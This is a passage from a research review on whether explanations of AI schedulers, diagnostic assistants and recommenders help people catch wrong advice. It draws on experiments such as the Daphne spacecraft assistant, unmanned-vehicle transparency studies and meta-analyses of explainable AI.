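| The sous-chef should plate twice | Simpler program | yes | 38.37 |

People did best with the neural network's tip, and 19% of them found the best possible schedule, compared with less than 1% in each of the other groups. The tip reduced the average by a modest 0.68 steps. People without a tip averaged 3.82 steps above the best possible result, so the tip achieved about 18% of the possible improvement.

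People who were told that the sous-chef should plate twice did worse than people who were told nothing, even though the sous-chef does plate twice in the best schedule. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the advice drew attention to the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time, and away from cooking, which was the bottleneck. Similarly, an operator who reads a true statement about a minor constraint in an explanation of a schedule may spend time on it that would be better spent elsewhere.

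When asked for their opinions, participants made more positive comments and fewer negative ones about the tip from earlier players than about the neural network's tip. More of them also followed the earlier players' tip, although it led to worse results. Many found it strange that the network's tip had the server, the slowest cook, make two burgers, especially since they had learned in the first two rounds not to let the server cook at all.

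Participants became more willing to try the neural network's tip with experience. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds, and some wrote that they had ignored it at first. In the first round without the chef, the group given this correct tip and the group given a popular but wrong one were only 0.07 steps apart. By the last round, the gap had grown to 0.48. An experiment with a single round would have found almost no difference between the two tips.

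People who received the neural network's tip also became more likely to follow another rule of the best strategy, that the server should chop once, which the researchers had not shown to anyone. This may reflect a better understanding of the game. It could also be a side effect, since a server who is busy cooking two burgers has less time to chop.

In the easier version, 1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers. In the last round, 35% of those given the neural network's tip found the best schedule, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. The paper's main text gives the average for people with this tip as 22.5 steps, but a table in its appendix gives 22.99. The average without a tip was 23.86, so the tip saved either 1.4 or 0.9 steps.

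The groups in the harder version may not be perfectly comparable. Bastani and colleagues recruited 1,400 people for each version, but the harder one has results for only 1,011. If a puzzling tip made weaker players more likely to quit, the remaining players in the group shown that tip would look better than they should.

### What people ask and which answers they prefer

Two other studies collected participants' questions and preferences but did not ask them to improve a schedule. Their findings can help designers decide what to explain, but cannot show that an explanation leads to better decisions.

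In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and about 90% were contrastive, meaning the participant asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. The alternative was often implicit, as when a participant asked why the plan included an action at all.

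The most common question, asked 75 times, was why the plan included a certain action. Only 17 questions were about why an action was missing. This low count doesn't mean that why-not questions are unimportant to operators, because the viewers had made no requests of their own that could be missing from the plan. A satellite operator whose customer is waiting for an image would look for it in the schedule straight away.

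Krarup and colleagues, like Khan, answer such questions by forcing the alternative into the model, so that the user can compare the new plan with the original. They also tried the system with users and report benefits. The new plan shows only one way of meeting the user's wish, and another plan might meet it without giving up the same goals. By contrast, when an answer of the kind Eifler and colleagues tested lists q as a goal the user would have to forgo, every plan that meets the wish gives up q. This difference is important for someone deciding what to sacrifice.

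Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules*, studied what people think of explanations for unmet preferences. Their program, EXPRES, explains schedules that assign employees of the bank J.P. Morgan to a limited number of desks. The bank ranked four kinds of preference in this order: a minimum number of days in the office, important meetings, days with the employee's working group and favourite weekdays.

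Suppose Edith wants a desk on Thursday, but all five desks have gone to other people. For each desk, EXPRES looks for a preference ranked at least as high as Edith's that belongs to the person who got it. It then shows her these reasons, for example that three people needed the day to reach their minimum, one had a meeting and one had to be in with a working group.

Pozanco and colleagues call an explanation sound if each reason in it meets these conditions. This is a weaker test than Khan's, because the program does not force Edith into the schedule to check that these preferences keep her out. A refusal usually has several sound explanations. In simulations with 10 employees, the program found an average of 44.5 explanations for each unmet wish for a favourite weekday. Pozanco and colleagues suggest choosing the reasons an employee finds most convincing, but those may not be the reasons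 that determined the schedule.

Ten employees who had made schedules with the bank's tool wrote explanations for two refusals, one in a team of 8 and one in a team of 20. They took a little over three minutes per explanation, while the program took less than a second. None of their explanations gave a sound reason for every desk.

Pozanco and colleagues then showed six explanations for each refusal to 28 employees whose own schedules came from the tool. The program wrote three of the explanations and colleagues wrote the other three. Each employee chose the three they found most satisfying. The program's explanations received 55 of the 84 choices for the smaller team and 51 of 84 for the larger one.

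The employees could not have judged whether the explanations were true, because they saw only one person's preferences and schedule. The human explanations were also fairly weak competition for the program's, because the researchers had selected them for variety, not quality, and some were hard to follow. The most popular human explanation for the smaller team was only that too many people had asked for Thursday. Seventeen of the 28 employees chose it, more than chose one of the program's three complete explanations. Vague explanations can evidently satisfy people who only want to know that there was a reason.

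This may be enough for Edith, who cannot change the schedule, but it would not be enough for the person who makes the schedule and wants to find her a desk. No employee in the study had to act on an explanation, and Pozanco and colleagues left the question of whether explanations make people more satisfied with their schedules to future work.

### What carries over to operators

Eifler and colleagues write that NASA employees would have been ideal participants for the rover task but could not take part for administrative reasons. Fouilhé and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for experts, though they suspect that experts would ask more complex questions and gain more from a conversation.

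Some of the findings probably carry over to operators. Nobody can keep dozens of overlapping conflicts in mind, and an operator with an unfamiliar set of requests faces much the same search as the participants did. A complete and accurate list of conflicts would probably speed up that search too. But experienced operators already know many of the usual conflicts, so without explanations they would do better than lay participants, and explanations would help them less.

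The participants also knew exactly how many points each goal was worth. Chan and colleagues found that real planners often work out what they want while they compare plans. Explanations might be more useful to these planners than the experiments suggest, because learning what they must give up to reach a goal can change how much they want it.

Participants also used the planning tools for only 15 to 30 minutes, while operators may use a tool for years. Results from the kitchen game suggest that people sometimes need several attempts before they benefit from counterintuitive help, so short experiments may underestimate how useful such help is to operators.

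The most important difference is that lay participants cannot tell when the model is wrong. In all of the experiments that measured scores, the model was correct by definition. If the program reported that a truck had too little fuel for another delivery, that was a rule of the game. A rover planner who reads that an observation does not fit because a drive takes an hour may know that such drives usually take 40 minutes. The explanation helps this planner find the wrong figure, correct the estimate and keep both activities. A lay participant who read the same explanation would give up one of them.

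Eifler and colleagues asked participants who had not been given explanations what they would have liked to know, and 14% of the answers were about what the planning model allowed. Some wanted to know whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up, or whether a guitar could stay behind at the music lesson. The explanations in the study covered only conflicts between goals, so they did not answer such questions.

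The experiments also gave people no faulty schedules to detect. They can show whether explanations help people choose between goals when the model is right, but they cannot measure hit rates, false alarms or appropriate reliance. Researchers could add a fault and tell lay participants the fact that reveals it, such as the usual drive time of 40 minutes, but participants who had just read this would know what to look for. An operator has to recall it from years of experience, among thousands of irrelevant facts.

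## Experiments in operator simulators

Experiments in operator simulators can show whether explanations help people notice that a scheduler is wrong. The experiments with lay participants could not, because the scheduler's model was correct by definition. In a simulator, participants supervise a spacecraft, a group of drones or a stretch of airspace, often under time pressure, while software proposes what to do. The experimenters know which proposals are wrong and can give every participant the same set.

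Few of these experiments involve schedules. In most, the software diagnoses a fault or recommends a plan, so the results may not fully apply to scheduling.

### Explaining the cause of a spacecraft fault

A crew on the way to Mars might have to deal with a failing air supply before an answer arrived from Earth. Researchers at Texas A&M University developed an assistant called Daphne to help such crews with anomalies, which are departures from a spacecraft's normal behaviour. *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people treated simulated anomalies in two sessions. Daphne gave a diagnosis and a recommendation in both sessions, but explained the diagnosis in only one. The researchers measured performance, workload, trust and situation awareness.

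*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the assistant is often wrong. The researchers divided 30 people into three groups, which used a high-, medium- or low-accuracy version of Daphne. Each person again did one session with explanations and one without. The researchers counted correct diagnoses of anomalies, timed the diagnoses, and used questionnaires for the other measures.

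Performance, trust, situation awareness and confidence were higher with explanations. Daphne's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust or situation awareness.

The better performance is real evidence of measured value, since the comparison was with the same assistant without explanations. But it doesn't show that people became better at spotting wrong diagnoses. Suppose explanations only make people follow more of Daphne's advice, whether it is right or wrong. The effect on performance is then:

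change in share correct = increase in share of advice followed × (Daphne's accuracy − people's accuracy on their own)

Suppose that people find the right cause half the time when they don't follow the advice, and that explanations raise the share of advice they follow from 70% to 90%.

| Daphne's accuracy | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 86% |
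| 65% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| 40% | 43% | 41% |
| Average of the three | 60.5% | 63.5% |

Average performance rises by 3 points, although nobody gets better at telling right advice from wrong. Only the group with the inaccurate assistant does worse. An experiment with several levels of assistant accuracy can reveal this pattern if the researchers compare the effect of explanations at each level and analyze the cases with wrong advice separately.

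The results for trust are less reassuring. Explanations raised trust even though each person's assistant was equally accurate in both sessions. That could be an improvement for people who had trusted an accurate assistant too little, but it probably wasn't for those with the inaccurate one.

However, the experiment does not show that accuracy has no effect on trust. If the groups were equal, each had only 10 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The comparison between sessions used all 30 people and measured each against themselves, so it had the same chance of detecting a change of about half a standard deviation (of the individual changes). The experiment was therefore much better at detecting an effect of explanations than an effect of accuracy.

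#### More detail when the diagnosis is uncertain

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of explanation. Basic explanations described in words how likely each diagnosis was, while advanced ones gave numbers and a detailed justification. Each participant had one session with each kind, and both sessions included anomalies with a fairly clear cause and anomalies with high uncertainty. Participants performed significantly worse when uncertainty was high, and the advanced explanations were particularly effective at improving their performance in those cases.

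An example shows why numbers might matter more in uncertain cases. Suppose a fault has two possible causes, each repair takes 10 minutes, and a 3-minute check would identify the cause. A crew that skips the check and starts with the more likely repair wastes 10 minutes if it is wrong. The check saves time on average only if the probability of the more likely cause is below 70%. At 90%, the expected waste from skipping it is 1 minute, and at 55% it is 4.5 minutes. If an assistant calls the cause "likely" in both cases, the crew can't tell whether the check is worth doing.

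The advanced explanations differed from the basic ones in both their numbers and their justifications, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. Every session included explanations, so the experiment provides evidence about how much to explain but, unlike the 2025 experiment, not about whether to explain at all.

Advanced explanations can also help more under high uncertainty because there is more room for improvement. Suppose people diagnose 90% of clear cases correctly with basic explanations and 92% with advanced ones, compared with 60% and 72% of uncertain cases. The gain is 2 points in the clear cases and 12 in the uncertain ones. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains are 20% and 30%, a much smaller difference. Designers can still use such a result to decide when extra detail is worth reading. For example, a crew could get a short explanation when the diagnosis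 is clear and a longer one when two causes are almost equally likely.

#### Trained crews

Laboratory participants may not respond to an assistant as trained crews do. In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne AT*, Josan (2022) expected Daphne, a virtual assistant for anomaly treatment (AT), to be valuable to crews, especially in time-sensitive tasks. Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) had 12 people resolve five anomalies with Daphne and five without. According to Texas A&M Engineering, participants resolved more anomalies in less time and had a lower workload with Daphne, but their situation awareness did not change significantly.

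The same assistant did not significantly change how quickly professionals resolved anomalies. Eight crews of four, which included NASA engineers and pilots, used it during 45-day stays in HERA, a NASA habitat for simulated missions. Daniel Selva, one of the researchers, attributes part of the difference to training and experience. The crews had more time with the assistant, and the researchers had a limited number of anomalies to show them, so a crew that had seen an air-filter fault before might recognise it without help.

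Both studies compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so neither measured the value of its explanations. But the contrast between their results is a reason for caution in applying the explanation experiments to trained crews. If trained people save less time with a diagnosis, they may also benefit less from an explanation of it. They could also benefit more, because they know more to check the explanation against. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison between sessions with and without explanations, using trained crews.

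#### Kinds of explanation and what people prefer

Daphne's two kinds of explanation differed mainly in how much information they gave, but explanations of about the same length can also differ in the kind of information they give. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation in a simulator where the situation keeps changing while the person works. The study measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference.

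Experiments should measure both performance and preference so that researchers can check whether people work best with the explanation they like most. In a simulation that keeps running, even a true and clear explanation can arrive at the wrong moment. Someone reading why the software changed course a minute ago may miss what it is doing now. Researchers cannot detect this problem in a test that lets people read for as long as they like.

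### Approving or aborting a Mars landing

Deciding whether to approve a plan is closer to an operator's work than making a diagnosis is. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to decide whether a probe should follow a proposed landing trajectory or abort.

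Participants first judged the trajectory themselves from a set of figures, such as heating and acceleration over time. An AI "Mission Computer" also evaluated it, then showed its decision and reasons, for example that the heating looked risky and the landing figures looked bad. The participants then made the final decision. Asking for a decision before showing the advice is hard with whole schedules, but it was easy here because the only choices were "execute" and "abort".

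The experiment compared such explanations with information about the task and its surroundings that let people better judge the trajectory for themselves. Both led to similar agreement on the final decisions, raised people's confidence in their own decisions and increased mental demand by similar amounts. But people given the task information were less inclined to rely too much on the AI and better at saying in which conditions it made mistakes.

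This result is useful for designing explanations of schedules. The AI's explanation was a verdict on figures the participants had already seen. Someone who is told that "the heating looks risky" can do little except believe it unless they know how much heating the probe can withstand. Information about the task gives them their own standard for judging the explanation. A message that "storage is tight" has the same weakness, but a list of the storage each image needs lets the operator find the wrong entry.

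The timing of such information also matters. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) varied the amount of context people had, and found that giving people context at the start improved their first and final judgements and made them better at recognising where the recommender was likely to fail. An operator might benefit in the same way from seeing the limits and estimates behind a schedule before seeing the schedule.

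### Recommended plans for several vehicles

Researchers who study operators of unmanned vehicles usually use the term "transparency" rather than "explanation". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "transparency" for information that lets people follow in real time what an AI system is doing, and "explainability" for information about why it did or recommended something. In practice the two overlap, because a transparent display often includes reasons for the software's actions or recommendations.

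Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known experiment on accepting or rejecting a plan, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. The participants were trained for the study and were not serving operators. They directed air, ground and sea vehicles, and for each mission a software agent offered its first-choice plan and an alternative.

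Each participant used three versions of the display. The simplest showed basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also added its predictions and how uncertain they were. With each version, the agent's first choice was wrong in three of eight missions because the agent did not account for outside information such as the commander's intentions.

People using the more transparent displays accepted the agent's first choice more often when it was right and rejected it more often when it was wrong. Unusually for a study of this kind, trust and perceived usability also rose while workload and response time did not.

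Transparency may have helped because the agent's errors came from lacking information that the participants had. A display of the agent's reasons could show them, for example, that it had chosen the faster vehicle without accounting for an order to stay out of sight. A rover planner who knows that an estimate is wrong is in a similar position, but has to rely on experience instead of a briefing.

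The result may also depend on how often the agent was wrong. Its first choice was right only 62.5% of the time, so there was good reason to check it. Suppose people reject 80% of the wrong plans and 20% of the right ones. If three plans in eight are wrong, 71% of their rejections are correct. If only one plan in 20 is wrong, this falls to 17%. Operators who discover that most of their rejections were mistaken would probably check less carefully, and the display might then help them less.

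#### When extra information makes things worse

More transparency about an agent's reasoning does not always help people decide which of its suggestions to reject. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) examined this in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, in which people guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough.

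When the agent gave its reasons, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A third version also showed how old the agent's information was, but people were unsure what to make of this and went back to accepting more of the wrong suggestions. They could check the reasons, but they had no way to tell whether old information was still true. A satellite operator might react similarly to a note that a cloud forecast is six hours old, unless the tool also shows how much forecasts usually change in six hours.

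#### The wider evidence

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* systematically reviews 17 controlled experiments. In six of them, people responded to the software's proposals. Two of these used similar tasks in which participants defended a base with several unmanned vehicles. In others, participants checked which of two plans best met a set of criteria, looked for broken constraints in a proposed drone mission, or accepted and rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart. Looking for broken constraints is especially similar to checking a schedule.

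The review concludes that transparency shows promise for improving situation awareness and performance, without adding to workload, when people respond to proposals or supervise the software. It also finds that results vary with the task and how well the display integrates the extra information. This overall trend is weak evidence of how well people reject wrong proposals, because "performance" can mean speed, overall accuracy or something else.

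Researchers can recruit a fair number of professionals for experiments of this kind. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret a system that avoids collisions and groundings, using 16 simple and complex traffic situations and four levels of transparency. Testing several levels is more informative than comparing some transparency with none, because researchers can see when more information stops helping. The same design would suit schedules, with successive levels showing the rejected request, one of its conflicts, all of its conflicts, and the estimates behind them.

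### Controllers and nurses

Air traffic controllers manage a plan that changes minute by minute. When two aircraft are on course to come too close, software can suggest a turn for one of them. The European research project MAHALO studied how controllers respond to such suggestions. The researchers varied how much the display showed about the suggestion and how closely the suggestion resembled the controller's own way of working, which they call conformance.

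A controller may accept a suggestion because its explanation is convincing or because it matches what they would have done anyway, so it makes sense to study the two together. An experiment that changed only the explanation might find almost no effect on acceptance if all the suggestions were familiar.

An earlier study by Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, shows why acceptance alone is a poor measure. The researchers recorded how working controllers solved conflicts, and a short time later showed them the same solutions, disguised, as the software's advice. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than different ones, but still rejected roughly a quarter of their own.

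There are often several safe ways to separate two aircraft, so a controller who rejects one of them is not necessarily making a mistake. The controller's preference may just have changed from one day to another. The same is true of many schedules. If researchers count every rejection of a valid schedule as a false alarm, they will include some harmless changes between equally good schedules. They can avoid this by scoring the schedule before and after each change and counting only changes that lower the score.

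In *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2016) studied scheduling on a hospital labour ward, where an experienced nurse assigns each patient a room and a nurse. They trained a program on experts' decisions, then had nurses and doctors judge its recommendations in a simulation. Some recommendations were good and some were deliberately poor. A robot gave the advice in one condition and a computer in the other.

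The participants accepted 90% of the good recommendations. They accepted poor advice and rejected good advice about as often with the robot as with the computer. When the quality of the advice changed during the experiment, they adjusted better with the robot.

This study tested how software should present its advice. It did not compare advice with and without an explanation, so it cannot show what an explanation would add. It does show that researchers can give qualified professionals both good and bad scheduling advice and report the two kinds of error separately. It also suggests that explanations may have little room to improve how people respond to good advice. If people already accept 90% of the good advice without an explanation, an explanation can raise acceptance by at most 10 percentage points, and most of its value would have to come from helping people with the bad advice.

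### Detecting a wrong recommendation

The experiments with unmanned vehicles and the Mars landing suggest that an explanation helps people reject a wrong recommendation when it gives them something to compare with what they already know. Displays of the agent's reasons helped because people could notice what the agent had ignored. The AI's verdict on the landing figures helped less than information that let people judge the figures for themselves.

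In the storage example, assume that request B actually needs 0.7 GB, but the scheduler uses 0.8 GB. Three explanations of why A is missing would all be faithful:

| Explanation | What an operator who knows B's true size can do with it |
|---|---|
| There is too little storage for A. | Accept it, or search all the storage figures |
| A conflicts with B and with C. | Question the two conflicts |
| A needs 1.0 GB and B needs 0.8 GB, but only 1.7 GB is free. | See that the figure for B is wrong |

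An operator who doesn't know B's true size would learn nothing about the error from any of these explanations. The third might even be the most persuasive, because its arithmetic is correct. This is probably why the same explanation can help one group detect errors and make another group more trusting. Researchers could test this by giving half of the participants the relevant fact, mixed with many irrelevant ones, and comparing the explanation's effect on the two halves.

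Evidence that explanations *only* raise acceptance is harder to find in these experiments, because it requires separate results for right and wrong advice. The Mars landing experiment comes closest, because people who received explanations over-relied more on the advice. The higher trust in Daphne regardless of its accuracy is consistent with this concern but does not show that people accepted more wrong diagnoses.

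### The cost in time and attention

Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload, but their participants made one decision at a time. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) studied people monitoring several autonomous drones. Experts in the field and participants recruited online saw explanations of the drones' decisions, and the online group reported a higher workload as the number of autonomous actions and explanations increased.

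Actions and explanations increased together, so this doesn't show that the explanations made the scenes more demanding. People might have found the same number of actions even more demanding without explanations. Testing this would require scenes with the same number of actions but different numbers of explanations.

The study also found that pairing each event with the drone's response to it shortened the messages and helped people distinguish between the drones' decisions. Grouping related information, including images, in one place saved them from switching between parts of the screen. The online participants and the experts had similar views of the drones' autonomy and showed similar automation bias, so expertise did not noticeably protect the experts from accepting too much.

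Whether a given reading time is worthwhile depends on how often the recommendation is wrong. If the only benefit is the time saved by catching errors early, an explanation pays for itself when:

reading time < share of schedules with a fault × increase in hit rate × time saved per fault caught

Suppose an explanation raises the hit rate by 40 percentage points, and each fault caught in advance saves an hour of later work. If three schedules in eight are faulty, as in the experiment with unmanned vehicles, the explanations save time overall as long as operators spend less than 9 minutes reading about each schedule. If one in 20 is faulty, the limit is 72 seconds. The limit is lower still if the explanation leads to needless changes. A minute's delay may also matter far more in an emergency than during routine planning.

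Showing an explanation only when the operator asks for it reduces this burden, but the operator then has to suspect a fault before reading it. This works for why-not questions, because a request missing from the schedule prompts the operator to ask. It works less well when an estimate is wrong but the schedule looks complete.

### From diagnosis to scheduling

Diagnosis and scheduling both involve checking a machine's conclusion. An anomaly has a cause regardless of what anyone wants, and the crew can check a diagnosis by examining further readings and, often, by seeing whether a repair works. But whether a schedule is right depends partly on what people want. More telemetry would not settle, for example, whether one scientist's image is worth more than another's.

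Daphne and a solver also differ in where their uncertainty comes from. Daphne infers a hidden cause from incomplete evidence, so its conclusion can be uncertain even if all its information is correct. A solver that reports a minimal conflict has proved that the requests cannot all fit, according to its model, so it would be pointless to attach a probability to the proof. The uncertainty is in the model's inputs, such as how long a drive will take or how cloudy the sky will be. Dutta and colleagues found that detailed explanations help most under high uncertainty. This finding may therefore apply to those estimates, but it gives no reason to make a certain conflict sound uncertain or to explain it at greater length.

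The tasks differ even more in what people do after an explanation. People who reject a diagnosis can usually turn to the next cause on the list, and people who reject the agent's first plan can take the second, but an operator who rejects a schedule has to repair it. The experiments on diagnosis and plan selection can support the claim that explanations help people detect an error, but they cannot measure how well people repair a schedule.

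The Daphne results apply more directly to analysts who work out why an onboard scheduler skipped an observation than to planners who have to fit that observation into tomorrow's schedule. Much like participants in the Daphne experiments, the analysts have to diagnose a cause from incomplete evidence. The cause might be low power, a camera fault or an earlier activity that ran late, and numbers that show how close two causes are could help in the same way. Planners need to know which activities the observation would displace, and a better diagnosis of the failure answers only part of that question.

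## Why ratings of explanations and their effects diverge

In the experiments on plan explanations, people rated explanations as very helpful even in the rover task, where their scores hardly improved. They also rated conversation above templates but planned no better with it. Ratings and effects also diverge in research on AI advice for much simpler decisions, such as whether a review is positive. These experiments don't involve schedules, but many are larger, and they often include people who get the advice without an explanation.

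Researchers could easily overlook the gap between ratings and effects while they mostly asked for opinions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) notes that earlier experiments had concentrated on trust, preference and satisfaction, with little work on decisions. The problem persisted in later research. For a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many experiments) titled *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) assessed the full text of 221 articles from a database search and excluded 83 because they did not report how well people performed.

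### Preferring the less useful explanation

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. Participants judged 24 photographs. Of the 102 people in the final analysis, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only a simulated AI's recommendations, and 65 saw the recommendations with explanations. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong. For half of the photographs, the explanation showed four similar plates, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

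| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who found it more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but they caught more of the AI's errors with explanations that showed similar plates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because the AI was usually right, and people did slightly better with the ingredient lists when it was right.

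Explanations of either kind also seemed to help. People who saw explanations answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations and 46% for people without the AI. Somebody who accepted every recommendation would have got 75% right. The statistical test comparing explanations with recommendations alone treated all 2,016 answers as independent observations, although they came from 84 people, so that difference is less certain than it looks. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation does not have this problem, and Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments with the same main results.

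In the other experiment, 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but had to predict what the AI would decide. Of these, 62% preferred the similar plates, and accuracy was 64% with either kind. This result doesn't show which explanation helps people catch errors. Questions about what a scheduler would do if something changed also test people's predictions, so they can't replace a test in which people correct schedules.

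### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

In many earlier experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, who would have done best by always following it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave explanations more room to improve people's decisions. They chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews for which the AI was right 84% of the time, about as often as people were on their own. They also used 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. In total, they recruited 1,626 people online.

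Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Some groups also saw highlighted words or written arguments, either for the AI's answer alone or for its two most likely answers. In all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance further.

For the beer reviews, people averaged 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. The published standard deviations, with about 100 people in each group, imply a 95% interval of roughly −2.5 to 0.5 percentage points for the difference. Scores could have risen by 11 points, so this is good evidence that the explanation did not help much overall.

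The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong. For book reviews, however, the explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes about books without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to rely on the AI less.

Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that should have been better than the AI's. For each review, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing phrase to highlight for each of the two possible answers. With the beer reviews, 53% of people found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the AI's explanations. With the book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. The researchers had not planned this comparison of ratings and did not test it for significance. Accuracy did not improve significantly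 in either task.

### What the meta-analyses add

Meta-analyses put different experiments on a common scale by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of people's scores. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles, and Haag combined 27.

| Comparison | Source | Participants | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
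|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no help | Schemmer and colleagues | 5,083 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Explained advice and no help | Haag | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained advice and advice alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 999 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Explained advice and advice alone | Haag | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The first two rows show the benefit of the whole tool, while the last two isolate the effect of the explanation. As of 2022, the evidence could not rule out a moderate average benefit from explanations, a small harm or no effect. Haag's larger sample makes a moderate average benefit unlikely. If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with an explanation would outscore a randomly chosen person without one about 52.5% of the time.

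Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, based on flaws such as unclear randomisation or the exclusion of participants after assignment. The average effect was 0.28 in the experiments with a high risk of bias and 0.05, not significantly different from zero, in those with a low risk. Effects did not differ significantly between explanations that listed important features, those that gave examples and those that showed what would change the AI's answer.

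*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give them less attention. However, this analysis compared experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, so Haag's comparison of groups within the same experiment is a better test.

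A newer analysis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), seems to point the other way. AI agents collected and analysed 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more from AI help in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002), but these experiments may also have used better AI systems or more suitable tasks. The analysis tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, and Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. It doesn't overturn Haag's result, but it is a reason to repeat the direct comparison with newer systems.

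Some explanations can also work well even when the average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people inspecting pictures of electronic products for defects did better with explained advice than with the same kind of advice unexplained, and took about 4.5 seconds per picture in both cases.

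The meta-analyses by Haag and by Schemmer and colleagues included only classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed answers. Accepting or rejecting a schedule is similar, but repairing one means constructing a new answer, so their results may not apply to repair. None of the meta-analyses compared ratings with performance, so the evidence that the two diverge still comes from individual experiments.

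### Possible causes and how to test them

#### Fluent text feels like understanding

A well-written explanation is easy to follow, and people may take this ease as a sign that they understand the decision. That would fit the higher ratings for conversational explanations of plans, but people may have preferred the conversation for other reasons, such as being able to ask questions in their own words.

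Researchers could test whether fluent wording causes the divergence by writing four versions of the same why-not answer. Two would list all the conflicts and two would omit one, and each pair would have one version in polished prose and one in plain fragments. If fluency is the cause, polish will raise ratings even when the answer is incomplete, without raising the share of successful repairs. The researchers should also ask operators what would happen if they dropped a certain request, to check whether those who feel that they understand the polished but incomplete answer can predict the result.

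#### Checking costs more than accepting

Buçinca and colleagues think people accepted the recommendations to avoid the effort of examining the ingredient lists. In the prediction experiment, where people had to use the explanations, they rated the lists as more mentally demanding than the similar plates. But the researchers did not measure mental demand in the experiment with real decisions, so their account of what happened there is a guess.

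A small study offers some support. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates. Most people in the prediction task had also preferred these, but most who did the real task silently had not. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants examine the explanations more carefully. But these participants were mostly graduate students, so they may have had different preferences to begin with.

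In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they expect to gain. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, when they make checking easy enough to be worthwhile. The researchers argue that the explanations in much earlier work did not make checking easier, so there was no reason to expect them to reduce overreliance.

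For example, suppose an operator believes that one schedule in five is faulty and that an undetected fault adds 30 minutes of later work. A check that always finds the fault then saves 6 minutes on average, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than that.

| Time to check without an explanation | Time to check with one | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 minutes | Checks in both cases |
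| 15 minutes | 3 minutes | Checks only with the explanation |
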